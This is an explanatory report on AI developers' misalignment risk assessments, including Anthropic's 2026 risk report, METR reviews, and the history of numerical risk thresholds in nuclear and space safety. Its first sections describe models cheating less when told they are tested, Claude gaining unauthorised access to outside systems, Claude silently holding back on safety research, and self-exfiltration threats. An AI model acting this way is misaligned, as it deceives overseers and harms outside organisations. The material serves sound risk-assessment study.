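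Anthropic combines four arguments to rate how likely unknown pervasive misalignment is. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the training actually used. Based on all four together, its rating is "very unlikely". Combining arguments this way is reasonable if they can fail separately, but several of these depend on the same assumption.

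That assumption is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The absence of observed plotting is good evidence that there is none if the claim is true, but if it is false, the clean record of earlier models, the test results and the monitoring data all lose much of their value. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts many of its other claims would then fail too.

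Claim 1 rests mainly on tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at concealing what they were doing. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal those too, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Errors in training have also weakened the evidence. Anthropic found that its grading process had accidentally included the model's written reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but it later found more.

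One experiment in the report shows how a good test result can be misleading. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when they described the exercise as a test for cheating. The description barely affected the same model before this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained this model to misbehave, the result does not show that Mythos 5 behaves this way.

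Anthropic is less confident in its rating for context-dependent misalignment, which relies more on experience and judgement. It mainly argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz objects that calling misalignment context-dependent is not very reassuring, because the context might be that the model is sure nobody is testing it.

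Anthropic's argument about mitigation is that a model trying to cause harm would probably need many attempts, some of them monitored, and that one detection could be enough to stop it. If monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, their chance of catching at least one of sixty would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But if they miss every attempt for the same reason, more attempts don't make detection more likely. The argument is also weak where a single success might be irreversible. Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that the damage would be limited if Model 2 copied itself out of the company.

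### The term for everything else

Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to rating *U* as low. Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment might play out, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has an answer to each. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic repeatedly lists the clearest form of a danger as a pathway, judges that pathway unlikely, and concludes that the danger is probably absent. This reasoning works only if the unlisted forms are no more likely or harmful than the listed ones.

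His main objection draws on machine learning, where developers test a model on "held-out" examples that it did not train on. If Anthropic had built its defences without thinking about these eight pathways, their success against all eight would be some evidence of how they would handle a ninth. But Anthropic designed the defences with the eight pathways in mind, so their success shows only how they handle dangers it has prepared for.

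Listing threats in advance works better for weapons than for misalignment. Making a pathogen takes a series of physical steps, and Mowshowitz is more willing to believe that an assessor can list the bottlenecks and check each one. There is no comparable series of steps that every misaligned model must follow.

The same eight pathways appeared in February, so later events can partly test them. In February, Anthropic included the possibility that models would make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Mowshowitz points out that the August definition excludes honest mistakes, although he thinks most of the harm in the OpenAI failures that led to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what the models were trying to do. None of those events was a catastrophe, so they do not refute a list confined to catastrophic pathways, but they do suggest that the boundary may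 be in the wrong place.

For *E*, Anthropic argues that a dangerous flaw would be hard to engineer without detection and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a smaller purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

### From "very low" to "low"

In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February, then raised the rating to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's reason for the change, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating and that it raised the rating because it had become less certain.

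More uncertainty is a sound reason to raise an estimate of expected harm. Harm cannot fall below zero, so doubts about a very low estimate mostly add worse possibilities. But even without that uncertainty, the total could not be "very low" under the formula, because a sum of harms cannot be smaller than any of its parts and Anthropic had rated *E* as low. Mowshowitz noticed this and would lean towards "medium".

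The events that prompted the change also fell outside the report's argument, since cyberattacks are not among its core threat models. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how much events in one area should lower confidence in another. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft against internal documents and messages, and the model wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company". It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but outsiders cannot judge how much the redacted incident matters.

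### Would anyone notice?

Two discoveries bear on the assumption that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. First, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious traffic.

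Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people testing the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and found a handful that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap therefore probably did little harm, and it is not evidence that any model is misaligned. But it shows that a safeguard can be off for eleven months while the company relies on it. Anthropic wrote its February report during that period and did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

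The second discovery came after OpenAI disclosed its own incidents, which prompted Anthropic to search its old cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on whether these were the only ones. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case in them, from January.

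In all four cases, the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so this was known misalignment, and the August report rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low.

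Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a misaligned model when it did not notice these intrusions. The comparison is fair but has limits. Only a minority of the 141,000 runs contained an intrusion to notice. Anthropic's mitigation argument also mainly concerns models working inside the company, whereas these tests ran in an environment a partner had built. And the evidence was in the transcripts all along, so the incidents are evidence that people can overlook unhidden misconduct, but they are little help in judging whether models can hide it.

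Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about intrusions over the internet, but the filter would miss misconduct that showed no signs of internet access.

A smaller incident resembles the listed pathways more closely. Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, for a controlled safety experiment. Claude was willing to refine existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Staff discovered this only three days later, when they read the work. Mowshowitz thinks reluctance was defensible given the request, but accepts that silently holding back on safety research is sandbagging, the first pathway on Anthropic's list.

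### METR and the automation of research

The misalignment argument has had only a light outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, though it removed nothing. METR has examined the sections on automated research more closely.

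In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low", relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

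METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that point. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the "very low" rating because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

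By August, Anthropic had a more direct test, CoBench, made of technical problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed the root cause of 62.8% of them, and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Evidence from other fields was more limited. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

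*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In November, METR agreed that the risk was low but suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

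### Words and numbers

As far as Mowshowitz can tell, Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". In February it rated different dangers "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", then summarized them all as low. If the words have no fixed meaning, nobody can multiply "low" by "somewhat low", or say what event would prove a rating wrong.

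METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Its range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The range is wide and extends to both sides of Anthropic's threshold, but readers can compare the estimate with the threshold themselves. Cotra (2026) did so the day after METR published, and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

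METR also stated an important conclusion only in words in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment, published in May, of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automatically generated summary, lists many measurements, including 44 documented incidents. But it gives the core finding as a verbal judgement that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without authorisation. One reader might take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 50%.

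In August, Anthropic put numbers on one very uncertain danger, a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz cites an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends, as it would be with ten such groups.

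The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low. But he could say which factor he disputed and why. For example, he considers 5–20% far too low for the chance of use or escape, given the history of accidental releases. He also points out that a 2% chance per decade is large for a disaster worse than COVID-19, though many people would call it low. Anthropic has not published such a range for its unlisted pathways. Any figure would be largely a guess, but readers could at least see whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

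## How would a numerical risk threshold work, and what evidence would it need?

A risk threshold is the maximum probability or expected amount of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Setting one would define what counts as "low" risk before anyone estimated it. Unlike a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, a risk threshold is based on harm to people.

### Two kinds of limit

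One kind caps the probability of harm above a given severity. Let *H* be the harm that a decision causes over some period, *s* a level of severity and *p* the highest acceptable probability. The decision-maker may proceed only if

P(*H* ≥ *s*) ≤ *p*

For example, a regulator might allow a release only if the chance of its causing 1,000 or more deaths within a year is at most one in 10,000. The other kind caps expected harm at some limit *c*:

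E[*H*] = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … ≤ *c*

A cap on expected harm and a cap on probability can give different answers. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10 million. Expected deaths are ten in both cases, so a cap on expected harm treats the models alike. Under a one-in-10,000 cap on probability, the regulator would stop the first model and release the second, even though the second could kill far more people.

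Safety engineers avoid this by setting many caps at once. They draw a frequency-severity curve, which shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least *N* people. The regulator sets a limit line, often of the form *F*(*N*) = *k*/*N*ᵃ, and the curve has to stay below it. If *a* is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which makes the limit especially strict for large disasters. Adding up the curve's values *F*(*N*) for every *N* from 1 up gives the expected number of deaths per year, so an assessor can use one curve to check both the limit line and a cap on expected deaths.

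### What other industries count

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at how other industries set numerical risk limits. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, but they differ widely on large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat one in a billion as unacceptable.

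Regulators often set two risk limits. In the British nuclear industry, the risk from a plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

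Nuclear engineers also use core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that overheat and damage the fuel. The US benchmark is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Such accidents are too rare to count, so engineers calculate the frequency from smaller failures they can observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large use of this method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

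As a simplified example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the main and backup cooling systems each fail one time in 100 after a break. If those failures are independent, the core is damaged once in 10 million reactor-years. But a flood might disable both systems. If the backup fails one time in ten when the main system has failed, the core is damaged once in a million reactor-years.

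Aviation has a stricter limit for a narrower event. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once per billion flight-hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that these methods assume engineers can specify how a system may fail. Engineers can list a reactor's pumps and valves, but not every situation a general-purpose model will encounter.

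### Using one threshold to set another

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the better measure in principle but that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to depend on them. They therefore propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check models against it.

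They also see a more direct use, in which exceeding the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically stop a release. In both uses, the risk estimate informs the decision but does not determine it.

A risk limit must also specify which hazards it covers and over what period. US regulators once capped three hazards of rocket launches separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced those caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three combined. Under separate limits, a company could split its risks into enough categories to meet every limit while its total risk stayed high. A limit on risk over twelve months would fit the business year but miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

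### Building an estimate for AI

Few developers have numerical risk estimates to compare with such a limit. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts rather than historical data.

SaferAI has developed the most detailed procedure, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For an attack of a given kind, they calculate

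Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Analysts estimate each factor for a world without AI. They then choose a benchmark and ask experts how the factors would change if a model could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if it had full access to such a model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their reasons as a group and then estimate again. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

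*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Even one scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

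In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Where the team could compare people's estimates with the language model's, the probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's figures were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times apart. People also made mistakes. For example, one expert apparently overlooked the starting value and estimated a figure three times lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

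Other researchers have tried to represent the links between steps more fully. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. Analysts can use one to represent how a single weakness makes several defences fail together, and can update it when a new test result arrives.

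*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti imagined AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate of the increased yearly chance was 0.6%, compared with his 1.0%.

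The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to testing Righetti's main condition, and found no increase in how many novices completed the work with AI. A better result for the AI group would have changed one input to his calculation, but not another that matters just as much, the number of people who want to start an epidemic.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, doubt that anyone can yet justify a numerical threshold in biology. Cybersecurity analysts can correct their estimates against breach reports and simulated attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost nothing to check against. The structure of the calculation is also in dispute. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives a small number, which can understate the risk because an attacker may have several ways to complete one step.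 Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works.

The method is more limited for the threats that are hardest to test. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover loss of control, though there is no past rate of such events to start from. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, and gradual disempowerment is also a harm of this kind. Automated AI research has no precedent, so Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as the measure for it and proposed a threshold based on the speed of progress.

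### Why use numbers that are partly guesses?

Numerical estimates make it easier to find where people disagree, as Mowshowitz was able to do with Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons. Others can also notice when an estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, followed by yearly figures that show no change.

A common unit, such as deaths or dollars, also lets a company compare different risks. Without one, it might spend heavily on preventing a small cyber risk and neglect a larger biological one. Setting a limit in either unit involves uncomfortable judgements about the value of lives and of AI's benefits, but developers already make those judgements whenever they release a model, and publishing the limit lets others see them.

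The limit should also be set before the risk is estimated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that in standard risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before it analyses the risks.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should publish estimates for every source of risk, including dangers nobody has thought of. They say a company should publish its estimate even if it is a guess, and revise it later. They expect honest figures to show that continued development would be reckless. A developer that disagrees could publish its own figures in response.

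The usual objection to a numerical limit is that it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Karnofsky described the same pressure under capability thresholds. It may be worse under risk thresholds, because a risk estimate contains more judgements that an assessor can quietly adjust. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different stages of the calculation to separate assessors, some from outside the company, to make it harder for anyone to steer the final estimate.

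### Three million trials

Suppose a company wants to show by testing that a failure is rare. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials that a system with rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

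*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how to validate software on which lives depend. To demonstrate aviation's rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

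Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If someone with no strong initial view of the failure rate sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. Careful development, experience with similar systems and mathematical proofs can all add confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these could close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required. In practice, aviation regulators set standards for how companies develop flight software instead of asking them to demonstrate the required failure rate by testing.

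AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers can. Ten thousand runs without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about three in 10,000. But if users gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that limit would still allow up to 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on one prompt are closer to a single trial if the model fails only in situations they don't include. A model that recognises tests may also pass all of them and then behave differently in real use.

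Small samples provide even less information. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated attack on a company network in which GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. They propose stronger safeguards once the lower end of such an interval is above zero. In practice, one success is enough, because it rules out a rate of exactly zero. This is a sensible trigger for a dangerous ability, since one demonstration proves that the model has it, but no comparable demonstration can prove that a model is safe.

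Repeated trials are impossible for a catastrophe that affects the whole of society. If each year counted as one trial, it would take three million years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance was below one in a million. Any estimate of that chance therefore has to come from an argument about how the catastrophe might happen.

### When the argument may be wrong

An argument can yield a probability far smaller than the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

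P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

A safety report that estimates the risk at one in a million has given only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Recalculating the original estimate as one in a billion would hardly change the total.

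Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg note that a risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in the underlying theory, in the model built on it, or in the calculation. Capable people make such errors. The designers of Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

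The weak point of the formula is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument does not mean that the activity is dangerous. If that chance were one in 100,000, the total would stay close to one in a million. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in 1,000. An assessor has to judge how dangerous the activity would look without the argument. Natural collisions of similar energy offer some reassurance about a particle accelerator, but there is less evidence to draw on for AI systems more capable than any before them.

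Using independent arguments greatly reduces the risk from a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster when both fail is 1%, the possibility of error adds only one in a million to the total risk. Several of the arguments in Anthropic's August report are not independent because they all rest on Claim 1.

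### Estimates on both sides of the limit

Even a careful estimate may leave a range too wide to settle the decision. Righetti imagined a rise in AI capability, after which his 90% range for expected deaths was 1,200 to 305,000 a year. At the value per death implied by his $100 billion figure, this is roughly $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly by a figure of $100 billion, well inside that range.

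One answer is to average over the uncertainty and compare a single number with the limit. This works in principle, but the result may depend mostly on the least certain part of the range. Suppose the best estimate of a yearly probability is one in a million, with a 90% range from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, and the limit is one in 100,000. The best estimate is a tenth of the limit. But if the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the average is about one in 20,000, or five times the limit. A company could pass or fail depending on whether its analysts reported the best estimate or the average, and few experts could defend the exact shape of the curve used to calculate the average.

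An imprecise risk estimate can still be enough to accept or reject an option. If the whole estimated range is above the limit, the decision-maker can reject the option, and if the whole range is below it, they can accept it. The estimate is too imprecise only when the range includes the limit.

Anterola and colleagues found both situations in cybersecurity. They estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They compared this with a limit of $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's SB 53. Their calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. At the lowest value, the added harm would still be about $14 billion, which would exceed the limit even if they had also overestimated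 the other factors tenfold.

For access restricted to vetted users, the estimate fell below the limit at the low and central values assumed for cybercrime, but came within a factor of two of it near the top of the range. To stay below $1 billion at the central value, restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. Nobody has measured whether existing restrictions achieve this, and Anterola and colleagues used their own guesses. But they identified what auditors should measure, such as how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users get around the safeguards.

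The choice of limit also weakens the firm conclusion about public access. SB 53's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated $68 billion comes from many small frauds and thefts. The limit is only 0.2% of the central estimate for yearly cybercrime, and the calculation does not account for AI that helps defenders. Excluding all common, low-skill attacks would leave about $18 billion, still above the limit. Deciding whether society should forbid a widely useful technology for adding that much harm also requires considering its benefits, which the calculation leaves out.

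## Where have numerical thresholds and proxies failed, and where have they helped?

Accidents and wars have tested the numerical limits and estimates that engineers, economists and generals have long relied on. Where the numbers failed, there were four main causes: the model behind them was wrong, the analysts had left out a scenario, an organisation wanted a particular answer, or people had begun to treat a proxy as the goal. Most failures had more than one of these causes.

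### Pressure on the number: the Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

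NASA's estimate of the shuttle's reliability could be checked against the record of solid-fuel rockets. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

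The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and NASA lost two of them, about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Estimates for the main engines alone differed just as widely:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
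| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate by counting surprises. The engines had failed seriously some 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, mostly in the first half of that period. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, excluding known faults that nobody had fixed.

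NASA officials used a misleading number to justify their confidence in the shuttle's O-rings. The rings were not designed to erode, but on earlier flights hot gas had eaten into them, once to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as intended. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but it came from fitting a curve without understanding the process, and some of the measurements used to fit it were double what it predicted.

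Standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and certified an engine for only half the time its test samples had run without one. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest time at which it had found them. It then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman concluded that engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule under the original rules, so the rules were changed, each time with a plausible argument. He thought the managers might have exaggerated their figure to secure funding or sincerely believed it.

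He saw no such slippage in the flight software. An independent group tested each release as a hostile customer would, and any error it found led to a careful search for the cause. The group had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests.

NASA later adopted detailed risk analysis. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main causes, and it fell markedly only after accidents exposed them. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) built on those calculations, which put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Even the engineers had underestimated the risk. Just before the Challenger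 accident, a detailed analysis of the known dangers would have corrected much of the managers' error, but it would still have put the risk at only about a fifth of its true level.

### A useful method and an unreliable total: the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators tried much harder than NASA's managers to calculate the chance of disaster, but their early results were absurd. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that a contractor in the 1960s put the yearly probability of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The regulators recognised that the contractor had not properly accounted for common causes, which are single faults or events that disable several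 safety systems at once.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a far more serious attempt. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, led a team of more than 50 people that used fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to disable a system, to trace how accidents could happen. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC went further in its press release, putting the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion.

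After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, because it lacked data, used some wrong statistical methods and could not quantify common-cause failures. Other assumptions probably made the estimates too high, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as staff had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. Where data were poor, they recommended using it to identify how accidents might unfold, without pressure to give precise figures for what could not be quantified.

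The NRC accepted this in January 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The NRC said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took account of the criticisms.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A pump failure cut off normal cooling, the backup pumps did not supply water, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control panel suggested that the valve had closed, and the operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Before 1975, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than people had thought. It had not identified this exact sequence and had analysed reactors of a different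 design, but the accident involved both a small leak and human error.

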